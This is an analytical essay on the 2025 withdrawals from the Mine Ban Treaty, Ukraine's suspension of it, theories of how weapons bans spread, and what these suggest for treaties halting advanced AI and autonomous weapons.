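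The war in Ukraine has since weakened the second of Kalniņš's reasons. By November 2024 Russia was attacking more often with small groups of infantry than with armoured vehicles, and the United States gave this as its reason for sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines. A government can also avoid the cost of guarding minefields by storing its mines and laying them only in a crisis. But Merilo reached his conclusion after the change in Russian tactics had become clear, and three months later his defence minister recommended leaving. Finland's government finished a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether Finnish officers had changed their minds.

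Ministers may also have had good reasons to overrule their commanders. A weapon may still be useful even if a general says the army can manage without it, and a government may want to prepare for a worse war than the one its officers are planning for. Even so, the assessments make it hard to argue that military necessity forced these governments to withdraw.

### Harm to civilians and the precedent

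A country defending its border lays mines on its own land, so its own citizens are the most likely to step on them later. Human Rights Watch reports that local authorities in Finland and Poland still receive requests to clear mines and other explosives left over from the Second World War and other conflicts. Supporters of the withdrawals can reply that occupation would be far worse for civilians than a marked minefield. This reply is strong if the mines would help to prevent or defeat an invasion, so the dispute again depends on their military value.

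African members, led by South Africa, urged the five withdrawing countries to reconsider and warned that withdrawal would undermine confidence in the treaty. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said the global consensus against the mines was "starting to fracture". India, South Korea and other non-members have argued for years that they support the treaty's aims but have special security needs. Five European members have now adopted nearly the same position, which makes it harder for the remaining European members to dismiss that argument when others use it.

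### Production since the exits

Lithuanian and Finnish officials told Reuters that their countries would start making anti-personnel mines in 2026 for themselves and Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuania and Finland to start domestic landmine production for themselves and Ukraine*. Poland also planned to produce mines, place them along its eastern border and perhaps export some to Ukraine, Common Dreams reported, citing another Reuters story. Polish production could legally begin on 20 February 2026.

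In March 2025 the trade newspaper *Defense News* reported that Poland was considering one million mines for its borders with Russia and Belarus. Poland had destroyed slightly more than that by 2016, and Finland had destroyed one million by 2015. In November 2026 Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* reported that Poland and Finland planned to make millions of mines.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines does not list Estonia or Latvia among the countries planning to produce mines. This fits their commanders' doubts, but Finland's forces had expressed similar doubts. Estonia and Latvia could also buy mines from their neighbours.

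None of the five withdrawing states appears to have laid any mines. The latest Landmine Monitor, as ABC News summarised it in November 2026, lists Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as the governments responsible for new mine use. A week later, Global Rift still described the withdrawing states as planning to lay mines.

The export plans may matter more for the treaty than the national stockpiles, because the treaty's clearest effect on non-member producers has been to deny them customers. Ukraine is still a member, so it would break the treaty if it bought mines from Finland, Lithuania or Poland, and its purchases would give new factories a foreign market. The United States set a precedent by supplying Ukraine with mines in 2024.

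### Ukraine's notice and its legal case

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that he had signed a decree proposing that Ukraine leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Leaving would not have freed Ukraine to use mines, because the treaty does not release a member during a war. Ukraine instead passed a law, dated 15 July, suspending the treaty, and on 18 July notified the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The suspension was to last until the war ended, and the bill contained criteria for deciding when that was.

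Ukraine's legal argument relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine, which agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Ukraine says it relied on this promise when it signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and that Russia's invasion removed the basis for its agreement to the treaty.

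The International Campaign to Ban Landmines rejects this argument on three main grounds:

- The ban applies "under any circumstances", including war, and the treaty allows no reservations. A temporary exemption for one war would amount to a reservation.
- A war is not an unforeseen change. The negotiators expected that members would be at war and wrote a rule for that situation.
- Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from using Article 62 during an armed conflict.

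The third ground is weaker than the campaign suggests. Article 73 provides only that the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves those questions to other law. The second ground is much stronger. Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and they plainly foresaw war, because the treaty forbids members to leave during one. Ukraine might answer that nobody foresaw an invasion on this scale, but the rule makes no exception for large wars.

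Ukraine's moral case for suspension is stronger than its legal one. It did not start the war, Russia is not a party to the treaty, and any mines Ukraine lays on its own territory would be defensive. Global Rift cites an official Ukrainian estimate that about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of the country, may be contaminated. New mines along the already heavily mined front line would probably close off less usable land than new minefields in a country at peace. But each new mine would add to the clearance work, and Ukrainian civilians would bear most of the risk.

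### Evidence of Ukrainian mine use

Ukraine seems to have begun using mines well before the suspension. Investigators have reported that Ukrainian forces fired rockets carrying small PFM-1 blast mines into and around the city of Izium in 2022, while Russia occupied it. Ukraine says it is still looking into those reports. It told other treaty members that it was complying with the treaty in June 2024 and again in June 2025, a month before it announced the suspension.

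The International Campaign to Ban Landmines concluded, largely from soldiers' posts on social media, that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, on an unclear scale. Drones apparently delivered some of them, according to UN News (2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) reports signs that Ukraine is also making mines, including types for drones to place. Ukraine still has old stocks that it should have destroyed by June 2010, so it had mines even before the American deliveries. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) treats Ukraine's mine use as a grave breach of the treaty.

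The Ottawa treaty did not stop Ukraine from using mines, but it may have limited how many Ukraine used, and it affected what the government would admit. For three years the government denied allegations and promised to investigate them. In July 2025 it began to openly claim a right to use mines.

### How the other members responded

Several members, including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia, sent the UN Secretary-General formal objections to the suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In the final report of their annual meeting, held in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025, the treaty's members affirmed that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to engage further with the other members. Abramson notes that Ukraine did not attend.

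The meeting was milder about the five withdrawals, which were lawful. In its report, it expressed "regret" and called them a setback to efforts to make the treaty universal. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this wording understated how seriously the exits would damage the treaty's aims.

The members clearly rejected Ukraine's suspension on legal grounds but had little means of enforcing that position. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking the ban, and many of the governments that objected also support Ukraine's defence. Their statement still matters for future cases because, if they had accepted the suspension, any member could have claimed the same right at the start of a war.

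In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the treaty, of laying new mines along their border and formally asked for clarification under the treaty. Cambodia denied this, saying the mines were old, and sent its reply in October. A British expert who studied photographs thought the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months. The procedure did not establish who had laid them, and the Monitor's 2026 edition still attributes them to unconfirmed actors. Neither government claimed a right to use mines, even though their forces fought for four days that July.

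### Who joined and who stayed

The Marshall Islands ratified the Mine Ban Treaty on 12 March 2025, and Tonga joined on 25 June, two days before the Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, bringing the membership to 162, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon's Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Five of the 35 states now outside the treaty are former members.

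The treaty has only four fewer members than at its peak, but the loss is more serious than a drop of four. In 2025 every European Union member (27) and every NATO member except the United States (31 of 32) belonged to it. The exits reduced those numbers to 22 and 26. The five states that left border Russia and might fight a land war, so the accessions of the Marshall Islands and Tonga do not make up for their loss.

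Lebanon joined the Ottawa treaty during a conflict on its own territory, as Matúšů notes in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), and its neighbour Israel is not a member. Human Rights Watch argues in *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that this should remind other governments why such treaties matter. Lebanon shows that a threatened state can accept the ban, but it stood to gain help with clearance and did not have to give up a weapon its army was counting on to stop an invasion.

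Like the five, Norway belongs to NATO and borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension. Fear of Russia therefore does not fully explain which countries left. However, Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, and its reputation was more closely tied to the ban because it hosted the final treaty negotiations.

The rule against leaving during a war may have hastened the exits, since a government that might one day need mines has to decide while it is still at peace. If the negotiators had allowed wartime withdrawal, as the United States wanted in 1997, Finland might have waited, but Ukraine could have left lawfully in 2022. The rule kept Ukraine legally bound but did not prevent it from using mines.

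The five followed the treaty's procedure, giving notice and waiting six months, but the treaty could not keep them in once they judged the threat serious enough. No other member had left by November 2026. The members scheduled their first annual meeting since the exits for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in Geneva, with Zambia presiding, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*. It is too early to tell whether the stigma against mines will still restrain the five now that the treaty no longer binds them. Stronger evidence would come if Finland or Poland built large stocks and still chose not to lay them in peacetime, or if another member that feels threatened gave notice of withdrawal.

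## Explanations of why the bans spread

Most political scientists who have written about the landmine ban attribute its spread to campaigners and to pressure between governments. A rival explanation is that most governments gave up weapons they hardly needed. Both can explain why a state joins a treaty. Their predictions differ more for a state that comes to want the weapon back, so the European withdrawals are a useful test.

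### The norm cascade

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. They divide a norm's development into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how states should behave, persuade a first group of governments. They need an organisation to work from and a way of describing the problem that makes familiar conduct look wrong. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped to found the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, is one example. Senator Leahy and the founders of the ICBL also fit this description.

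Once enough states have adopted the norm to reach a tipping point, others follow quickly. Governments and campaigners praise states that conform and criticise those that don't. Leaders give way because they want legitimacy, want their country to belong, and want others to think well of them. In the final stage, states internalise the norm and stop debating it. For example, few people now ask whether medical staff should have immunity in war.

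The clearest evidence for this pattern comes from women's suffrage. The first American women's rights convention met in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards some did so without any.

For landmines, Finnemore and Sikkink document only that adoption sped up, but it is plausible that its causes changed too. Leahy counted campaign groups in at least 30 countries in 1995, and 122 states signed the treaty two years later, so many governments probably signed without facing a strong campaign at home. We would expect this in a cascade, but also if those governments had nothing to give up by signing.

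### Sixty states in May 1997

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. They report that 60 states supported a landmine ban by May 1997 and that 124 states then "ratified" the treaty in December. Those 60 states were 32% of the UN's 185 members, which is close to a third. But in December 122 states signed the treaty and only three ratified it, and signing commits a government to much less than ratifying.

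The date of the tipping point is harder to defend. About 50 governments publicly supported a ban in October 1996, and 97 signed the Brussels Declaration in June 1997. The jump from 60 to 97 in roughly a month looks like a cascade, but the organisers had announced the Brussels conference the previous October, and some signatories had probably decided well before they signed. The date also depends on how support is measured. In December 1996, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution urging a binding ban, which would put the tipping point at least five months earlier.

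Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest, in a footnote, that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful proxy for critical mass. The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force in March 1999, fifteen months after 122 states had signed it, so by that measure the cascade came before the tipping point.

They wrote after the outcome was known, and they acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting when or where one would. Finding the month when a successful norm passed their threshold of a third of states also doesn't test the threshold, because every norm that most states adopt must pass a third at some point.

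A better test would be a norm that won support from a third of states and then slowed, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions comes close. Forty-six states, or 24% of UN members, endorsed the Oslo Declaration in February 2007. In May 2008, 107 states (56%) adopted the treaty text, and 94 signed it that December. In the 18 years since, the total has grown to only about 124. This is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's account, which treats a third as roughly the minimum for a cascade and not as a guarantee of one. Campaigners therefore cannot predict from reaching a third whether a norm will keep spreading.

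Finnemore and Sikkink also hypothesize that some states matter more than others to a norm's spread. They call a state "critical" if the norm's purpose suffers without it. Their examples are France and Britain, which had produced mines and came to support the treaty in mid-1997, and South Africa, whose moral standing under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. By the same criterion, the United States, Russia and China were at least as critical, but they did not join. Finnemore and Sikkink answer that a cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. This is a reasonable answer if the cascade is measured by treaty membership, but a weaker one if the aim is for armies to stop using the weapon.

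### Networks, precedents and the burden of proof

In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that activists whose own government blocks them find allies abroad, who then put pressure on that government from outside. Their theory became known as the boomerang, as E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* recounts.

The landmine campaign fits this only loosely, because Western organisations founded it after working in mined countries. Beier (2003), in *'Emailed applications are preferred'*, accepts that these groups were pivotal but doubts that they amounted to a "global civil society". In late 2000 the ICBL advertised two jobs that required a degree, strong English and strong computer skills, and it preferred applications by email. People in many of the most heavily mined places lacked reliable internet access. Beier's complaint is mainly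 ethical, but it is also relevant to how the campaign worked. Its leaders could lobby diplomats in the corridors of disarmament meetings, which the peace movements of the 1960s and 1980s could never do.

Keck and Sikkink also argued that campaigns spread best when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and the chain from cause to injury is short. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the speed of the landmine ban supported this. Small arms and antivehicle mines do not fit the argument as well. A bullet injures people directly, but Beier points out that nobody managed to turn the momentum of the mine ban into similar limits on rifles and pistols. Antivehicle mines kill bus passengers as well as soldiers, but CCW members could not reach consensus even on a proposal to regulate them.

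Richard Price, a political scientist who had studied the taboo on chemical weapons, denied that a weapon's intrinsic cruelty determines whether it is banned. Price considered chemical weapons no more terrible than others that armies kept using. He argued that their association with poison, which states had already banned, helped sustain the prohibition.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Price applied this idea to landmines. Campaigners spread information through an international network, using graphic images of injuries. They also linked mines to weapons that states already condemned, above all poison gas, a tactic Price called "grafting". Price's *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* (2003), a review of seven books on activists who work across borders, reports further support for the idea from the norm against extrajudicial killings, which emerged quickly because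 human rights law already contained the principles it needed.

The treaties show traces of grafting. Austria's first draft of the landmine ban borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both the ban and that convention open with a promise "never under any circumstances" to do what they prohibit. The Convention on Cluster Munitions later used the same wording.

Price's other main claim is that campaigners reversed the burden of proof. At first they had to show that mines did more harm than good, but later officials who wanted to keep mines had to show in public that the weapon was worth the harm. The cluster munition talks are the best illustration, although they took place a decade after Price wrote. The core group's redrafting in 2007 required any government that wanted to keep a weapon to argue for an exception. Because governments made that change, campaigners cannot take all the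 credit for its effects.

Researchers disagree about whether campaigners do better by compromising or by holding out. Price discusses Rebecca Johnson's argument that they need both, because mass movements raise demands that make politicians nervous, and the politicians then turn to moderates for something "reasonable". At the Dublin conference, much as Johnson describes, campaigners chanted against all exceptions while their own experts negotiated one. But Price warns that establishing such a pattern requires systematically comparing successes and failures, and concedes some merit in the common criticism that researchers on norms do not study failures.

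### Why some weapons attract a campaign

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Charli Carpenter (2011) compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had campaigns and bans, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which at the time had neither a ban nor serious consideration of one. She concluded that the best-connected organisations in a network often make the decisive choice. If they decline an issue, the activists who care about it remain isolated.

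The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been raising concern about autonomous weapons since 2004, but other campaigners had virtually ignored its calls for a ban. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, that changed in 2012, when Human Rights Watch took up the subject. A coalition launched a campaign in London the following April. Carpenter would have predicted this order of events, but the technology was also advancing, which may have prompted Human Rights Watch and everyone else to act at the same time.

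A central organisation can start a campaign but cannot bring about a ban. The ICRC pressed for new law on cluster munitions soon after the Kosovo war of 1999, but Norway did not invite states to negotiate a treaty until 2006. In May 2026, thirteen years after the campaign against autonomous weapons was launched in London, Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) still warned of the "impending threat" of these weapons.

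Carpenter's theory also does not explain why the central organisations choose the issues they do. Carpenter later found that relations within a network shape how its leading members perceive an issue and the people promoting it. The central organisations may also prefer campaigns they can win. If so, they would tend to pick the weapons that armies value least, and the theory would partly overlap with the low-cost account.

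### The low-cost account

One explanation is that the bans spread because they required little of the states that joined. Belgium's army had last used anti-personnel mines in 1951, and France had last exported one in 1986. By 2008 Britain could destroy tanks with guided weapons instead of cluster munitions. Many other members had few mines or none, and the heavily mined ones could get help with clearance. States with large armies and hostile neighbours, such as India and South Korea, mostly stayed out.

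The limits of the bans also suggest that states had motives other than protecting civilians. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover antitank mines, an omission that is hard to explain by concern for civilians alone, and it lets soldiers fire Claymores by command. The cluster munition convention exempts the target-seeking shells that Germany and France wanted to keep, and its weight limit leaves a French runway missile outside the ban.

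On this view, governments also mattered more than campaigners. Canada's foreign minister set the deadline for a landmine treaty when only about 50 governments supported one. Norway took the cluster munition talks out of the CCW, and its foreign ministry paid for the study that damaged the M85's reputation. Governments wrote the voting rules that removed the veto, and campaigners had no vote. The bans gave middle powers the humanitarian success they were looking for and required little of them.

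This account does not easily explain the timing of the bans. Persistent mines were not obviously more useful in 1980 than in 1995, but nobody negotiated a ban in 1980. It also does not explain why defence ministries fought so hard to keep the weapons. Belgium's tried to keep 120,000 mines, and Britain's defended its last two submunitions into the final days of the Dublin negotiations. How much a military would lose by giving up these weapons is a matter of judgement, and campaigners worked to change that judgement. The ICRC's finding that mines had hardly affected the outcome of wars gave ministers a reason to discount their generals' warnings. To that extent, the view that militaries would lose little was partly a product of the campaign.

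The argument over whether governments or campaigners led the effort assumes a choice that few of the participants would have recognised. Jody Williams, the ICBL's coordinator, credited small and middle powers working together with civil society, according to Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. Canada's invitation would have been much riskier without an organised campaign ready to endorse it.

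Finland is the hardest case to settle because two explanations fit it well. It stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty until 2012, which suggests that its officials saw drawbacks to membership, but then it joined and destroyed a million mines. Peer pressure among European states could explain the change, and so could the fact that Russia looked less dangerous in 2012 than it does now.

The states that joined were probably those with little to lose by joining, and the treaties probably cover weapons those states could easily give up. The bans came when they did partly because of the campaigns and a few determined governments.

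### Four tests

None of these scholars tried to predict the four events in the table, so the entries are inferences from their arguments. Carpenter's theory is missing because it concerns which weapons attract a campaign and implies little about what governments do afterwards.

| Account | Exports restricted before use | Britain's reversal in 2008 | American restraint | Exits near Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
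| Norm cascade | No clear prediction | Britain follows its allies | Restraint grows as membership grows | No exits once states internalise the norm |
| Reversed burden of proof | Exports first, as sales abroad are harder to justify than self-defence | Britain yields when its evidence fails | Restraint lasts while use is hard to justify | Exits only with a convincing new justification |
| Transnational networks | If anything, use first, as it is closer to the injury | Britain yields to pressure at home and abroad | Restraint is strongest when campaigners have allies in power | Exits where campaigners lose influence |
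| Low cost | Exports first, where trade is small | Britain gives up weapons of little use | Restraint lasts until the weapon is useful | Exits when a threat makes mines valuable |

Most countries restricted exports first. That fits the explanation that states gave up what mattered least to them and the one based on the burden of proof about equally, because the small American trade in mines was both easy to give up and hard to justify. The American moratoria slightly favour the first explanation, since no senator opposed the one on exports but Congress repealed the one on use before it took effect.

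Britain's reversal is consistent with every explanation, so it is almost no help in choosing between them. The weapons had little value, the evidence supporting the M85 had been discredited, and Britain faced pressure from its allies and the public. Only the date helps a little, because if low value were the whole explanation, the decision would be expected to have come earlier.

American conduct in battle best fits the account that the bans spread because states gave up little of military value, since American forces are not known to have scattered antitank mines between 1991 and 2026 either, and no treaty bans those. American officials' statements fit the norm account. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that Washington would not have had to explain why it needed mines in Korea if there were no norm against them. They separate whether a norm exists from whether it changes behaviour, so the norm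 against mines could have been real and still have made little difference to American commanders.

Observers can easily credit stigma when a state stops using mines because it no longer needs them. Around 2013 Casey-Maslen wrote that few states outside the treaty "dare to use" anti-personnel mines, because of the stigma, and noted that even Russia seemed to have stopped laying them in Chechnya. Large-scale fighting in Chechnya had ended by then. Russia laid mines on a huge scale in its next major war.

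The withdrawals from the Ottawa treaty most undermine the claim that European states had internalised the norm, because if they had, parliaments would not have voted to leave within months of the first proposal. The view that states joined because they gave up little of military value explains the withdrawals better than any other, but less well than it first appears to. Latvia's and Estonia's commanders had advised that they did not need the mines, so those two countries might well have stayed if military value had decided the matter. Ministers seem to have responded more to the general threat from Russia than to any proven use for the weapon.

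The five withdrawals also resemble a norm cascade in reverse. Four defence ministers recommended withdrawal on the same day, and Finland followed two weeks later. A government that leaves alone takes all the criticism, whereas one that leaves with its neighbours is still conforming to its own group. Finnemore and Sikkink used conformity to explain why states adopt norms, but it could also lead states to abandon them.

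### How norms weaken

Finnemore and Sikkink accept that many norms fail, but the failures they describe come before the tipping point. None of their three stages covers states abandoning a norm they have already adopted.

Recent writing on the two treaties mostly treats the withdrawals as part of a wider decline. HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2026), from the research service of Canada's parliament, links them to broader pressure on arms control agreements and norms. The Harvard clinic cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures showing that worldwide arms transfers were 9.2% higher in 2021–2025 than in the previous five years, and that European imports rose by 210%, partly because of Ukraine's purchases. Rearmament on that scale would make governments reluctant to give up almost any weapon, even if their opinion of landmines had not changed. So these figures support the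 view that states joined the bans because they gave up little by doing so, at least as much as they support a decline in the norm.

The excuses violators offer, if any, are more informative. If such excuses are evidence of a norm, they should become fewer and weaker as the norm decays. By this test, the norm against anti-personnel mines has weakened but survives. The five governments that left the Ottawa treaty cited exceptional danger and did not argue that mines are acceptable in general. Ukraine first denied using mines and then made a legal case for suspending the treaty. The norm against cluster munitions looks weaker. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, about two months after it had ordered new cluster shells. Yet the following March an American admiral condemned Iran's cluster munitions as indiscriminate,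 which would have made little sense if the stigma had disappeared.

Finnemore and Sikkink's other sign is disapproval from other states. The members of the Mine Ban Treaty rejected Ukraine's suspension but responded mildly to the five withdrawals. The withdrawals were lawful, and alliance politics may also explain some of the mildness, since many of the remaining members belong to NATO and depend on the same frontier.

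## What the treaties suggest for a halt to advanced AI

Campaigners for a halt to advanced AI want a binding agreement that stops development of systems above some level of capability. Most aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their main proposals draw on nuclear and chemical arms control and hardly mention landmines or cluster munitions. This is understandable, because the Ottawa and Oslo coalitions could prevent injuries without the United States, Russia or China, while a single leading developer outside an AI halt might defeat it.

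### What the proposals cite

The campaign group ControlAI would start with national measures, as governments did with landmines. In the first phase of its plan, *A Narrow Path*, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions then protect those measures from rogue developers and rivalry between states. An earlier draft treaty that ControlAI's Andrea Miotti co-wrote, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique that tests ControlAI's plan against Chinese politics, objects that the plan mostly leaves out enforcement and incentives. This objection is serious because the early landmine bans came from governments with little to lose.

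The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted a treaty that would start with the two leading powers, the United States and China, and that other countries would join later (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Both would give up training runs above a set size, put large clusters of AI chips under joint monitoring and accept inspections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists precedents including the NPT, the START nuclear reductions, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the CCW, but not the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI says governments have done similar things before "to some extent", so regulating AI development is not a crazy idea.

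The protest movement PauseAI (2024) argued that individual countries, above all the United States, should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but that nobody could expect them to hold back for long while others continued. It therefore called for a treaty that every UN member signs, and for an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposal lists ways to detect forbidden training but no penalty for a state that refuses to sign.

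PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties on blinding lasers and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, as precedents. The laser ban came from the CCW, the forum that the landmine coalition left. CCW members adopted it by consensus in 1995, at the same review conference that failed to ban mines.

The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026) argues directly from the Ottawa process to AI governance. It finds the politics remarkably similar, because non-governmental organisations changed how the world saw mines while the great powers were deadlocked. It accepts that a mine is a physical weapon, while AI is a technology that runs through digital networks and has both civilian and military uses.

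### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a useful intermediate case between landmines and advanced AI. They rely on AI, and the campaign against them closely follows the landmine campaign.

Belgium's parliament again tried to set an example on 19 July 2018, when the Chamber of Representatives adopted the *Résolution visant à interdire l’utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018). The resolution cites the Ottawa and Oslo treaties as bans in which Belgium played a leading role. It calls on the government to help define "killer robots", to work with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban on their use, and to ensure that Belgian forces never deploy them. The Chamber reports a vote of 126 to none, with 12 abstentions. Dirk Van der Maelen, who sponsored the 1996 law on mine stockpiles, voted in favour.

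Belgium's resolution on killer robots only asks the government to act, unlike the laws of 1995 and 2006, although PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that lobbied for it, announced that Belgium had voted to ban the weapons. Two later attempts to pass a law failed. The first bill had not passed when elections were held in 2024. *Commission rejects Groen proposal to ban 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reports that the Chamber's defence committee rejected each article of the second. One opponent said a ban would hinder research in the defence industry, whereas in 1995 Belgium no longer had a mine industry to raise that objection.

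International talks on autonomous weapons have also followed a familiar course. CCW members discussed them for 13 years without starting to negotiate. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Four of the seven had also sponsored the failed 2006 proposal on cluster munitions. Peru's ambassador then suggested a deadline of 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

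The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

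*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how states cut back the text on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and both were removed by 3:30. The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a report due in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

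In 2006 Norway responded to a similar outcome by inviting governments to Oslo. No government appears to have issued such an invitation by late November 2026. Human Rights Watch (2022) urged supporters to leave the CCW and follow the example of the earlier treaty processes, and Løvold now thinks they will have to. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, is more cautious in Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), where he expects the choice to depend on progress in 2027 and 2028 and on the majority's political will. The new mandate makes leaving harder because opponents can accuse anyone who opens talks elsewhere of undermining it, as Borrie had feared over cluster munitions.

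A treaty outside the CCW could do some good without Russia and the United States, because autonomous weapons injure people one attack at a time. But it would probably attract fewer military powers than the cluster munition ban did. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and armies fighting in Ukraine depend on drones, many of which could be made more autonomous with a software change. Britain and Japan signed the Oslo treaty in 2008 but are reportedly among the opponents this time.

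### Harm that adds up and harm from one holdout

Suppose ten armies each lay mines that injure 600 people a year, for a total of 6,000. If eight armies stop, the total falls to 1,200. Each army that joins the ban prevents 600 injuries a year, whatever the others do.

Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, would build a dangerous system in two, three and four years respectively. If A and C give up the technology, B still builds one in year three, so stopping two of the three developers delays the first dangerous system by one year.

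| Developers that stop | Dangerous system arrives in |
|---|---|
| None | Year 2 |
| B and C | Year 2 |
| A and C | Year 3 |
| A and B | Year 4 |
| A, B and C | No set year, unless someone else starts |

The harm from mines adds up across all the armies outside the ban, whereas the date a dangerous AI system is built depends only on the fastest developer outside the halt. C's decision to stop therefore makes no difference unless A and B, which are faster, stop too.

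The example assumes the developers' schedules are fixed. B might slow down without A to race against or learn from, or it might speed up by hiring A's researchers and taking over its customers.

A more important assumption is that one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each of the three developers independently has a 10% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two developers stop, that chance falls to 10%, so a partial coalition removes most of the risk, much as with mines. If each developer's chance is 90%, the combined chance falls only from 99.9% to 90%.

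The case for a partial halt depends on how dangerous a single project is. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so in its view a treaty that leaves out one capable developer achieves little beyond delay. Someone who thinks each project is much less risky has more reason to want an agreement among willing states.

### What a coalition could copy

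A country without a leading AI company could ban superintelligence without giving up much, as Belgium did with mines. Such a law would barely change the date in the example, but it could expose drafting mistakes before they reached a treaty, as Belgium's 1995 law did with stockpiling.

Some countries could do far more on their own because they supply everyone else. According to MIRI, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML alone makes the machines that TSMC uses. TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so an export moratorium by either government would affect developers worldwide, an influence no small country ever had over landmines.

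A fixed date might also help, as Axworthy's did in the landmine talks, though most participants there already wanted a ban and the date did not bring in Russia or China. MIRI's summary divides the path to an agreement into stages without dates, which suits a negotiation with governments that have not yet decided on a halt.

The choice of forum may be the hardest thing to copy. The Ottawa coalition succeeded by letting a majority outvote objectors. MIRI's draft requires its governing council to decide unanimously, which gives the United States and China a veto each. The CCW has the same weakness, though there any of 128 states can block a decision, instead of two. MIRI has a good reason for the choice, since outvoting China would achieve little if China then carried on developing advanced AI. A coalition of smaller states could still agree on a text and test inspection methods, in the hope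 that the leading powers join later, though those powers have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 29 years.

The landmine treaty also bans its weapon in one clear sentence. A ban on superintelligence can be just as short, but inspectors cannot look for something that does not yet exist. MIRI therefore proposes limiting the amount of computation used in training. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and could not exceed 10²⁴. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵, ten times the proposed limit. An operation count is easier to verify than the failure rate of a submunition. But better methods get more capability out of the same computation, so MIRI would let a technical body revise the thresholds.

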